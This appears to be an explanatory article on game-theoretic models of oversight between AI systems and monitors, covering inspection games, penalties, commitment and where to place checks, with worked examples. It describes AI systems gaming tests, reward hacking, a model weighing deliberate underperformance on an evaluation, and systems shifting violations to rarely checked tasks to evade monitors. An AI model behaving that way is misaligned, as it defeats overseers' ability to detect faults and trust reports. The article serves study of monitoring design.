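# Game-theoretic models of oversight between strategic AI systems and monitors

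## Players, policies and what a fixed-policy estimate assumes

An oversight game is a mathematical model of an AI system and the monitor that checks its work, in which each responds to the other's behaviour. The approach comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment, and Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply his argument to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Oversight games are used mainly to forecast how often a system will break its rules under a given regime of checks, and whether a rate measured under one regime will hold under another.

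Suppose a company's AI coding system submits ten thousand changes a month to a shared codebase. A monitor, which may be an engineer, a review team or a second AI system, has time to read only some of the changes before they go live, and lets the rest through. AI agents carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the people who supervise them as usually being in this position, with actions and outputs arriving faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Occasionally a change contains something the company forbids, such as an edit that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault. The company also trains the system on the results, rewarding changes that go through and penalizing those the monitor rejects. The share of changes that the monitor reads therefore affects the training signal, and through it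 what the system submits next month.

It also matters which changes the monitor reads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained language models on coding tasks with a quick test on every answer and a stricter check on a limited share of those that passed. One rule for choosing which answers to check brought cheating close to zero, while choosing them at random under the same budget rule left it common.

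### The terms of the game

The players in the coding case are the system and the monitor. The monitor acts on behalf of the principal, here the company, which may set both players' rewards. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation the player can meet. One policy for the monitor is "Read every change to the login code and one in ten of the others". The system's trained weights, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output, determine its policy. A violation is an action that the principal has forbidden or would forbid. It goes undetected if the monitor never reads the change or reads it without recognising what is wrong.

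A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest change is worth 0 to the system, a shortcut that gets through is worth 1, and a shortcut that the monitor catches is worth −4. These numbers describe what training rewards, which may differ from what the company values. Agarwal and colleagues separate the two, with a principal who cares about the resulting behaviour and uses rewards only to steer it.

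A player's best response is the policy with the highest expected payoff, given the other player's policy. If the monitor reads 10% of changes at random and recognises every shortcut it reads, a shortcut has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, compared with zero for honest work. If the monitor reads 30%, the expected payoff of a shortcut falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The system's best response is therefore to take the shortcut every time at 10% and never at 30%.

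In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. "Read everything" and "never take a shortcut" are not an equilibrium if reading takes up the monitor's time, because a monitor facing a system that never takes shortcuts would do better to stop reading. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. His theorem does not establish whether players who adjust their policies step by step will reach one.

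A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, a monitor might read each change with probability 0.3. These choices must actually be random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models on a simple guessing game and on a task with prescribed choice probabilities, and found that no model reliably produced the prescribed probabilities without a randomisation tool. An AI monitor instructed to read a random 30% of changes may therefore read a different share, or follow a pattern that an opponent could learn. Using a random number generator outside the model avoids this problem. For the system being monitored, a mixed strategy is often more naturally understood as how frequently it takes each action across many tasks than as a random choice within each task.

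A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The coding case is not zero-sum if reviewing takes any effort, because the monitor loses the reviewer's time and no one gains it.

Commitment is a monitor's binding choice of a policy that the system can learn before it acts; economists also call this leadership, or a Stackelberg game. For example, a company commits to auditing 30% of changes if it selects them by lot, publishes the rule and leaves its reviewers no way around it, but not if it announces 30% and lets the share fall in busy weeks. When the audit is committed and visible, according to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), deterrence depends on whether the probability of an audit times its severity reaches a threshold. If the audit is hidden, or the monitor can still change it, agents respond to their belief about the audit rate. The problem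 then becomes an inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to violate a rule and the other chooses whether to spend resources on a check. For a system under training, the closest equivalent to a belief about the rate is the series of past checks that shaped its weights.

### What makes a system strategic

The terms "payoff" and "best response" suggest a player that calculates. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the standard solution of the inspection game assumes perfectly rational players who consciously randomise. If oversight models needed such players, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the models apply to a coding system.

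Game-theoretic models of oversight do not require conscious strategic reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour, and they distinguish this from a model that consciously reasons about rewards. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) similarly say that, for their purposes, a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, whatever the mechanism. Both positions fit a counterfactual test of whether the system would have behaved differently under a different monitoring policy. A system can pass this test through training, selection or planning, but a formatting tool whose rules a programmer wrote once and never revised fails it.

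The clearest cases of players adapting to a monitor come from selection, because few would assume that the players intend it. Kovařík and colleagues cite weeds that came to resemble the crop around them because farmers pull out the weeds they can tell apart. They also cite an experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers tried to keep out fast replicators by measuring replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. A company applies similar pressure when it retires the versions of its coding system that reviewers catch most often, and some of the surviving versions may merely be hard to catch.

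Planning can change behaviour within a single task. In an early case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would block its deployment. It wrote a plan to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its conduct and submitted the correct ones. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its answers, but if it does here, Claude answered correctly because it guessed that its conduct was being tested.

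*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests audits directly during training. The researchers trained a language model of under 2 billion parameters on scores from an inexpensive reward model, a second network that rates answers. They audited a random share of answers by replacing the original score with a more reliable one and subtracting a penalty if the original was too high by more than a set tolerance. Without audits, 41% of the model's gain in the original score was not matched by a gain in the more reliable score. With 2% of answers audited, that share fell to 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of audits, because they feed the more reliable score into training. Wang and colleagues therefore also had separate judge models compare the final answers with those the model gave before this training. On that measure, auditing 2% of answers barely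 helped, with the final answers winning 67.2% of comparisons against 66.6% without audits. With 20% of answers audited, they won 71.4%.

Wang and colleagues set the fines so that the audit rate times the fine was the same in both conditions. A player that weighed only the expected fine would have treated a 2% chance of a heavy fine and a 20% chance of a light one alike, but the trained model did not. They suggest this is partly because a rare, very large fine makes training noisy by letting a few samples dominate an update. The model was strategic in the sense that its behaviour depended on the checks, but it did not follow the best response predicted from the payoffs. An equilibrium computed for players that calculate their payoffs is therefore at most an approximation for a system like this.

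Training, selection and planning also differ in speed. Agarwal and colleagues stress that when incentives change, AI agents shift their policies gradually as training proceeds rather than all at once. Selection takes effect only with the next version. A system that plans can respond as soon as it has information about the checks, with no change to its weights.

### The fixed-policy estimate

A fixed-policy estimate is a forecast of harm that assumes one player will behave as before when the other's policy changes. The company in the example reads a random 20% of changes, finds shortcuts in 2% of those, and wants to know how many shortcuts it would miss if it read only 5%. The obvious method is to assume that 2% of changes would still contain shortcuts and recalculate the number missed.

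Write c for the share of changes the monitor reads, d for the probability that it recognises a violation it reads, and v(c) for the system's violation rate once the system has adapted to that share. Undetected violations then occur at the rate

v(c) × (1 − c × d).

When the share changes from c₀ to c₁, the fixed-policy estimate is v(c₀) × (1 − c₁ × d), while the rate after adaptation is v(c₁) × (1 − c₁ × d). The estimate correctly accounts for the monitor's change. Its error is the difference between v(c₀) and v(c₁), multiplied by 1 − c₁ × d, the fraction of violations that escape.

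Suppose a system makes ten thousand changes a month, 2% of them violations, and the monitor recognises every violation it reads. If the monitor reads 20% of the changes, 160 of the 200 violations go undetected. Cutting that share to 5% raises the fixed-policy estimate to only 190, which looks like a small increase for a large saving in reviewers' time. But if the system drifts to a violation rate of 6% under the lighter checks, the true figure is 570. The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor reads 50% of the changes, the estimate is 100 undetected violations, but if the heavier checks push the violation rate down to 0.5%, only 25 remain. A company that relies on fixed-policy estimates will therefore tend to undervalue its checks, both when it considers cutting them and when it considers adding more.

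A fixed-policy estimate is sound when the system's behaviour does not depend on the checks. A coding system that introduces a bug because it misreads a rarely used library will keep doing so at about the same rate whether reviewers read a tenth of its changes or half, as long as nobody trains it on their verdicts. The rate of shortcuts that look deliberate will also stay about the same for a while, however many changes are reviewed, if the weights are frozen and the system's inputs contain no information about the checks. The assumption of a fixed policy fails once the company retrains the system on what the monitor caught, chooses the next version based on its record under review, or deploys a system that can tell which changes someone will read. The simplest safety argument that Kovařík and colleagues consider for a coding assistant has this weakness, because it depends on a misaligned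 system misbehaving on a fixed 1% of inputs. If it did, 1,000 clean tests would reduce a 50% probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

The rate used in the estimate also needs care. If the monitor reads the changes that look most suspicious, the share of violations among them is a poor guide to the share among the rest. Violations that the monitor fails to recognise are even harder to account for. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when an automatic check supplies the reward in training and is the only source of feedback, the complete training record has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. More logging of the same check therefore cannot reveal these errors, and someone has to independently review a sample of what the check accepted.

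Forecasters can also hold the monitor fixed by mistake. A company that switches to a more reliable coding system may assume its reviewers will read as carefully as before, even though they now find fewer problems. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor does adjust, because stronger penalties deter the system and so weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with one of their designs. They set a rule for targeted audits to select 5% of the answers the model gave before training. Training changed the answers, so the rule came to select 8.2%, and the audits cost more than planned.

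Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should design tests to withstand strategic adjustment unless there is compelling evidence both that the system lacks the relevant capacities and that no selective pressure could produce the same behaviour without them. Few systems trained on their monitors' verdicts would qualify for that exception. But a system's behaviour can depend on the checks too weakly to matter. Wang and colleagues looked for answers bunching just below the threshold of their targeted audits, as taxpayers bunch below a tax threshold, and found an excess of 3.6 percentage points over random audits, with an interval that included zero. If v(c) is nearly flat over the range a company is considering, a fixed-policy estimate is good enough.

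A forecaster therefore needs to know the slope of v(c), and evidence about it comes from theory, experiments and field observation. In theoretical work, the slope is derived from the payoffs, so any mistake in the payoffs carries over to the slope. Experimenters set the checks at several levels and measure the violations at each, with people or trained models as the players, usually at low stakes and for a short time. Field observation covers real inspectors and AI systems in actual use, but its records contain mostly detected violations.

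## Theory: the one-shot inspection game

The inspection game is the simplest model that derives a violation rate from payoffs. It grew out of arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, which were the first serious attempts of the kind according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a first phase, from roughly 1961 to 1968, that concentrated on how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Inspectors with limited resources can verify only part of what a state does, and a state that means to cheat will consider where they are likely to look. After 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned attention to accounting for nuclear material, and analysts added statistics to the games because measurements are never exact. The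 models have since spread to many other fields that require inspection (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*).

Arms-control officials often complained that these analysts assumed a state might cheat on a treaty it had just ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would gain by deviating. Likewise, assigning an AI system a positive payoff for a violation in a model does not imply that the system intends one.

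### Two players with two actions each

In the simplest version, a system and a monitor face a single task. The system either violates or complies, and the monitor either checks or does not. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and they play only once, so their choices don't affect later tasks.

Suppose a violation raises the system's payoff by 2. If the monitor checks, the system also incurs a penalty of 10, which leaves it with −8. A check lowers the monitor's payoff by 1 and always reveals and stops a violation. An unchecked violation lowers the monitor's payoff by 10.

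| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| System violates | System −8, monitor −1 | System 2, monitor −10 |
| System complies | System 0, monitor −1 | System 0, monitor 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the system violates, the monitor does better by checking, but if the monitor checks, the system does better by complying. If the system complies, the monitor does better by not checking, and then the system does better by violating. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies. A player mixes two actions only if it is indifferent between them, meaning both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always take the better one.

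Write y for the probability that the monitor checks. Complying gives the system 0. Violating gives it 2 for certain, less 10 with probability y. The system is indifferent when

2 − 10y = 0, so y = 0.2.

Write x for the probability that the system violates. A check costs the monitor 1 whatever the system does, while not checking costs it 10x on average. The monitor is indifferent when

10x = 1, so x = 0.1.

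In equilibrium, the monitor checks 20% of tasks and the system violates on 10%. The two choose independently, so 8% of tasks (0.1 × 0.8) have an undetected violation.

This is the only equilibrium. If the monitor checked more than 20% of tasks, the system would never violate, so the monitor would have no reason to check. If it checked fewer, the system would always violate, so the monitor would do better to check every task.

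In general, if a violation gains the system g and the penalty is p, while a check costs the monitor k and an undetected violation costs it L, then

y = g/p and x = k/L,

and undetected violations occur on a share (k/L) × (1 − g/p) of tasks. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* gives the inspector a reward r for each crime it catches, instead of a loss for each one it misses, and derives a crime rate of the same form, k/r.

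A monitor that recognises only a fraction d of the violations it checks has to check more often to deter as much, and each check is worth less to it. The checking rate and the violation rate are both 1/d times what they would be with perfect detection. With d = 0.5, the monitor checks 40% of tasks, the system violates on 20%, and 16% of tasks carry an undetected violation.

### Doubling the penalty

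If the principal doubles the penalty to 20, the equilibrium rate of checks falls and the rate of violations stays the same. The system is now indifferent when 2 − 20y = 0, so the monitor checks 10% of tasks instead of 20%. Violations stay at 10% because neither the cost of a check nor the loss from a missed violation has changed. Undetected violations therefore rise from 8% of tasks to 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If the monitor kept checking 20% of tasks, the expected payoff of a violation would be 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2, and violations would stop. But the checks would then find nothing, so the monitor would cut them.

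Each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs because it is the rate that makes the other indifferent between its two options. If the system violated on fewer than one task in ten, the monitor would expect to lose less than 1 by skipping a check, so it would stop checking. If the system violated more often, the monitor would check every task. The penalty doesn't affect this threshold. A higher penalty means that fewer checks are needed to make a violation unprofitable, so the monitor checks less and the system violates as often as before. With a penalty of 200, the monitor would check 1% of tasks and miss a violation on 9.9%.

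Changes to the monitor's payoffs have the opposite pattern, as the same calculation shows for several changes to the example:

| Change to the example | Checks | Violations | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| System earns 1 for complying | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Monitor's loss from an undetected violation doubled to 20 | 20% | 5% | 4% |

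The larger penalty does not hurt the monitor, whose average loss per task is 1 in both cases. Checks account for 0.2 of that and undetected violations for 0.8 before the change, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 after it. The principal may do worse. If a company loses 50 from each undetected violation but its reviewers bear only 10 of that, the company's average loss per task rises from 4.2 to 4.6.

Agarwal and colleagues derive the same "paradox of penalties" for an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its answers. In their equilibrium, the share of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. But rewarding the auditor more does not reliably improve behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which rewards for inspectors changed violation rates in counterintuitive directions.

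A higher penalty does reduce violations if the monitor collects it. Avenhaus models ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the probability of a check times the fine equals the fare, so inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The association is indifferent between checking and not checking when fines just cover the cost of inspection, so the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine would halve both shares.

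Avenhaus reports that the actual frequency of checks in Munich was close to the predicted one. However, in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors in time, and that passengers differ in how often and when they travel. If fare dodgers can recognise inspectors, this breaks the model's assumption that the passenger chooses without knowing whether a check is coming.

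### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Economists had published a similar model of tax compliance by 1986, but the wider debate began with *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989). The paper compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. The more the person hates getting wet, the more often they will stay in, but the chance of rain stays the same. Treating the police like the rain implies that a higher fine will reduce speeding.

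Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. He traces the error to decision theory's assumption that the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on what the decision maker does. This assumption holds for rain but not for the police, who relax when drivers obey the law and step up enforcement when drivers speed. He proves that in equilibrium neither a heavier penalty nor a reward for obeying the law changes the rate of violation, and that both reduce enforcement. In his account, a legislator can change how often people break the law only by changing the enforcers' payoffs.

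Tsebelis anticipates the objection that no single driver affects what the police do. A driver can reasonably take the chance of a patrol as given, but a legislator or analyst who adds up millions of drivers is wrong to hold the patrols fixed. An AI system differs from a single driver because one set of weights may produce all ten thousand of a month's code changes. When its policy changes, so does the violation rate that the monitor faces.

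Tsebelis argues that the result does not need highly rational players. He claims that it also holds if players have slightly uncertain payoffs, if they switch to whichever action has been giving better payoffs, or if the police plan ahead while the public does not. The claim about switching needs qualifying, because crime and inspection rates may match the equilibrium only on average. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* models large populations in which more successful behaviour spreads by imitation, and the rates never settle at the equilibrium. Crime makes inspection worthwhile, inspection drives crime down, inspectors then inspect less, and crime returns. The rates average out at the equilibrium over a full cycle, but a company that measured violations in a single month could find far more or far fewer than the equilibrium predicts.

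In smaller populations, the size of the penalty can matter. Chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group, and in the paper's simulations crime was more likely to die out when the penalty was either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Penalties in between carried the greatest risk that crime would take over. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. These findings assume that players learn only by imitation, so once nobody violates there is nobody left to copy, but a system under training could discover the violation again by chance.

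For empirical support, Tsebelis cites Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime. That finding is weak support for the claim that punishment has no effect. Tsebelis notes that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a deterrent effect in the data. Researchers have since tested the prediction directly in laboratory games with people.

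### Repetition and additional players

The first published objections appeared a year later in *Crime and Punishment*, an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990). William Bianco argued that the game should be modeled as repeated. Repetition can matter because a violation today may bring more checks tomorrow. A system might then comply even when it would gain from a single violation, and a monitor might keep checking to discourage later violations. Folk theorems prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes in a repeated game that are not equilibria of the one-shot game. The penalty may well affect which of these outcomes are possible, but the theorems do not predict which one the players will reach.

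Peter Ordeshook objected that a two-player model is too small and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. At least one of Tsebelis's general claims is wrong. He states that any two-player game without an equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one in mixed strategies. In one counterexample, two players each choose one of two rooms and show heads or tails. If they are in the same room, one player wins a point from the other when the coins match and loses a point when they differ. If they are in different rooms, both lose five points. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, but there is one mixed equilibrium in which both players always choose the first room and another in which they always choose the second. The error affects Tsebelis's extension to games with more actions but not his two-by-two result. Tsebelis replied by defending his original analysis and adding further arguments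 for it.

In a paper also titled *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that whether the result holds depends on how a player is linked to the others, including those in a similar position. With some kinds of links, a change in a player's own payoffs does change its behaviour in a mixed equilibrium.

A variant of the worked example shows how this can happen. Two AI systems, A and B, each submit one change to a shared batch. The monitor must check the whole batch or none of it. Checking costs it 1 per batch, and each undetected violation still costs it 10. The monitor is indifferent between checking and not checking when the two violation rates add up to 10%, for example at 5% each. If the penalty doubles for A alone and the monitor keeps checking 20% of batches, A stops violating, while B is still indifferent and violates on 10% of its changes. The monitor has no reason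 to check less, because B would then violate every time. The higher penalty therefore deters A completely but leaves the total number of violations unchanged. If the principal doubles the penalty for both systems, checks fall to 10% and the total still does not change.

### An offence that takes two

*Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) describes a case in which a higher penalty also reduces the total. Earlier work on how to divide penalties between the two sides of a corrupt deal had assumed a fixed probability of detection. Spengler makes detection depend on the choice of an inspector. A briber decides whether to offer a bribe, an official who has received one decides whether to return the favour, and the inspector decides whether to inspect. The official keeps the bribe either way, but gains more by returning the favour because corrupt dealings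 rest on a norm of reciprocity.

When all three players mix, each acts just often enough to make another indifferent. The inspector sets the inspection rate so that this rate times the penalty for returning the favour equals the official's extra gain from returning it. The official returns the favour just often enough that the briber's chance of getting it makes up for the bribe and the risk of punishment. The briber bribes just often enough for corruption to justify inspecting.

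As an illustration, let the bribe be 2 and the favour worth 6 to the briber, while returning it gains the official 1. The official faces a penalty of 5 for returning the favour, and the briber faces penalties of 5 for bribing and 5 for accepting the favour. Compared with not inspecting, an inspection gains the inspector 9 if it uncovers a completed deal and 4 if it uncovers a bribe without a favour, and loses it 1 if there was no bribe. Spengler's formulas then give these rates:

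| | Inspections | Bribes | Favours returned, after a bribe | Completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | 20% | 12.5% | 60% | 7.5% |
| Official's penalty doubled | 10% | 13.8% | 45% | 6.3% |
| Briber's penalty for bribing doubled | 20% | 11.1% | 80% | 8.9% |

A higher penalty for the official lowers the inspection rate, as in the two-player game. But fewer inspections make bribery safer, so the briber stays indifferent only if the official returns the favour less often. Completed deals therefore fall, although bribes become slightly more common. A higher penalty for the briber has the opposite effect. The inspection rate stays the same because it depends on the official's payoffs, so the briber is willing to bribe only if the official returns the favour more often.

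Spengler's result therefore extends Tsebelis's reasoning to a game with a third player. If the official always reciprocates the bribe, perhaps because the penalty for doing so is very low, the model reduces to the two-player game and the penalty on the briber does not affect the violation rate. The closest case in AI oversight is a coding system whose shortcuts are deployed only if an AI reviewer approves them, while an auditor checks both systems. The model would support penalising the reviewer, provided the reviewer gains something by cooperating with the coding system.

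### What the penalty result assumes

The result depends on the players choosing simultaneously. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had claimed that it holds regardless of the order of moves, because if police enforced the law more than the equilibrium requires, violations would stop and the police would then want to cut back. That argument works only if the police can still cut back, and a monitor that has committed to a policy cannot.

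If a monitor cannot commit to an inspection rate, the rate it announces may not be believable. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies a principal that commits to payments for an AI agent but not to a rate of inspection. The principal can credibly announce that it will inspect some of the time only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. In the worked example, an announced rate of 30% would not be credible, because if the system believed it and complied, the monitor would save money by checking nothing.

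Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that, even with simultaneous choice, the result holds only if the changes in payoffs are small enough and the players choose among separate actions rather than from a continuous range. In the worked example, cutting the penalty from 10 to 5 leaves violations at 10%. Cutting it to 1.5 makes a violation profitable even when the monitor catches it, so the system violates every time and the monitor checks everything.

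Each player must also know the other's payoffs, at least approximately. Tsebelis's argument about uncertainty covers only uncertainty close to zero, and larger uncertainty about the monitor's costs can reverse his conclusion. Suppose the cost of a check varies evenly between 0 and 2 from task to task, depending on how busy the reviewers are, and the system cannot tell which tasks have low-cost checks. The monitor checks whenever the cost is below 10x, which is a share 5x of tasks. The system is still indifferent when the monitor checks 20% of tasks, so violations settle at 4%. Doubling the penalty cuts checks to 10% and violations to 2%, and undetected violations fall from 3.2% of tasks to 1.8%. The penalty now deters violations because the monitor drops its highest-cost checks first, and the remaining checks are worth making even when violations are rare. If the cost varies only between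 0.9 and 1.1, doubling the penalty lowers violations only from 9.4% to 9.2%, which is close to Tsebelis's result.

Uncertainty about the system's gain matters less. Suppose the gain varies uniformly between 0 and 4 across tasks, the cost of a check is again 1, and the monitor cannot tell which tasks offer a large gain. The system violates on the tasks where it gains most, and the monitor adjusts how often it checks until violations occur on 10% of all tasks, whatever the penalty.

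Finally, the monitor must check only when checking is worthwhile. If a company makes its reviewers read 20% of changes, however few violations they find, the checking rate does not respond to violations. The forecast of no violations after the penalty doubles would then be correct, provided that the system adapts fully to the new payoffs.

AI monitors may need so few resources for each check that resource use hardly affects whether they inspect. In the basic game, the violation rate falls to zero as resource use does. But false alarms give a monitor another reason not to inspect. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible and reduce the monitor's payoff, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, even if inspection itself uses no resources. For example, suppose such a check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest changes. Each uncaught violation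 lowers the monitor's payoff by 10, and each false alarm lowers it by 2. The monitor is then indifferent about checking when the system violates on 1.1% of tasks. If the check wrongly flagged 20% of honest changes, that figure would be 4.3%.

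## Theory: what a monitor gains by committing to a policy

In the equilibrium of the worked example, the monitor loses 1 per task on average, because it would stop checking if the system complied. Committing to a checking rate can reduce this loss. Suppose the company binds its reviewers to check a random 21% of tasks, and the system knows this. A violation then has an expected payoff of 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1 for the system, while complying gives it 0, so it complies on every task. The monitor loses only 0.21 per task, all of it from checking.

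Michael Maschler described this arrangement, known as inspector leadership, in 1966. The inspected party has a duty to comply, so it can hardly announce that it will violate. Von Stengel explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) that the inspector can publish its inspection probabilities and leave each decision to a roulette wheel that others can verify. A 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir also presents leadership as a natural fit for inspection games.

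### The monitor's loss at each rate

The monitor commits to checking each task with probability y. If y is below 0.2, the system violates on every task, and the monitor loses 1 on each task it checks and 10 on each it doesn't, or 10 − 9y on average. If y is above 0.2, the system always complies and the monitor loses y on average. As y increases from 0, the monitor's average loss falls gradually from 10 to 8.2, drops to 0.2 when y passes 0.2, and then rises to 1 when the monitor checks every task. The monitor does best by committing to a rate just above 0.2.

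Von Stengel proves the general version for games where each player has two actions and the players' preferences form a cycle, as they do here. The leader does best by committing to the same probability it would use in the simultaneous equilibrium. The follower then always complies, whereas in the simultaneous equilibrium it sometimes violates. The leader gains, and the follower's payoff stays the same, at 0 in the example.

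All of this gain comes from randomising. A monitor that could commit only to checking everything or nothing would check everything and lose 1 per task, which is no better than it does without commitment.

Doubling the penalty to 20 now helps. The system complies once the monitor checks just over 10% of tasks, so the monitor's loss falls to about 0.1, while the loss without commitment stays at 1.0. In the notation used earlier, the monitor loses k without commitment and about k × g/p with it. The same calculation gives these losses for other changes:

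| Change to the example | Checks needed to deter | Loss with commitment | Loss without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an undetected violation doubled to 20 | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Monitor recognises only half of violations | 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With commitment, the system's payoffs determine how many checks the monitor needs. The monitor's own payoffs determine how much it loses by making those checks, but they no longer affect the violation rate, which is zero in every row.

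Commitment also changes the result when checks can raise false alarms. The earlier example had a check that uses no resources, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest changes. Without commitment, the system violated on 1.1% of tasks, for an average loss of 0.11. If a false alarm does not hurt the system, a committed monitor deters violations by checking just over 22% of tasks, and loses about 0.02 per task to false alarms. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) rely on the same principle for inspections over time. They assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the other side complies even though false alarms can occur.

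The most general result comes from von Stengel and Zamir (2010), who prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that in two-player games a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The main reason is that the monitor, as leader, can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium, and the system's part is still a best response to that. If another commitment is better, the monitor can choose it. They state the result for sets of payoffs because the monitor may have more than one possible equilibrium payoff when the system, as follower, has several best responses. They also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so a company cannot assume that the guarantee holds when one monitor faces two AI systems that respond to each other.

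### Choosing where to check

So far, every task has been alike, and the monitor has chosen only how many to check. A Stackelberg security game fixes the number of checks and models the choice of where to make them. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a game in which a defender has limited resources to protect a set of targets. An attacker observes the defender's strategy, which may be random, and picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the defender covers it and one for each if not. These payoffs usually depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender covers it.

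In oversight, the targets can be types of task, and a target's coverage probability, c, is the chance that the monitor checks it. The system's expected payoff from a violation there is c times its payoff if the target is checked plus (1 − c) times its payoff if it is not.

Suppose a coding system submits one change of type A and one of type B, and the monitor has time to check one of them. The system makes one violation. If it goes undetected, the monitor loses 4 in type A or 1 in type B, and a check that finds the violation prevents the loss. Assume for now that the game is zero-sum, so the system gains whatever the monitor loses. If the monitor checks A with probability q, a violation in A costs it 4(1 − q) on average, and a violation in B costs it q. The system picks whichever is larger. The monitor does best by making them equal:

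4(1 − q) = q, so q = 0.8.

The monitor then loses 0.8 wherever the violation is. If it checks A less often, the system moves to A and the loss is higher. If it checks A more often, the system moves to B and the loss is also higher.

Suppose the monitor has been dividing its checks evenly between A and B. A violation in A was worth 2 to the system on average and one in B only 0.5, so every past violation was in A. If the monitor assumes from this record that the system will behave as before, it will check A every time and expect to lose nothing. The system will then move to B, which is now unchecked, and the monitor will lose 1. Under the same assumption, the monitor also ranks the options wrongly, since it expects a loss of 0.8 from the 80% rule and zero from always checking A, which is the worse rule. If a violation in B caused a loss of 3 instead, the monitor would lose 3 by always checking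 A, compared with 1.7 under the best mix.

Records from the 80% rule would also be misleading. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the system puts 80% of its violations in B, where the monitor rarely looks. The monitor catches 80% of the violations in A and 20% of those in B, so it finds equal numbers in each, even though B has four times as many.

Commitment brings no gain in a zero-sum game, because the monitor can guarantee the same loss of 0.8 without it, though announcing the 80% rule does no harm. Commitment can help when the system's payoffs differ from the monitor's losses. Suppose training rewards the system equally for an undetected shortcut in A or in B, so it takes the shortcut wherever the monitor is less likely to check. A monitor that commits to checking A 51% of the time leads the system to choose B and loses 0.51, while without commitment it would still lose 0.8. But the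 51% rule works only if the monitor is right about the system's payoffs. If the system instead gains what the monitor loses, it will take the shortcut in A, and the monitor will lose 1.96. The 80% rule limits the loss to 0.8 in both cases, so it is safer for a monitor that does not know the system's payoffs.

### When the system is indifferent

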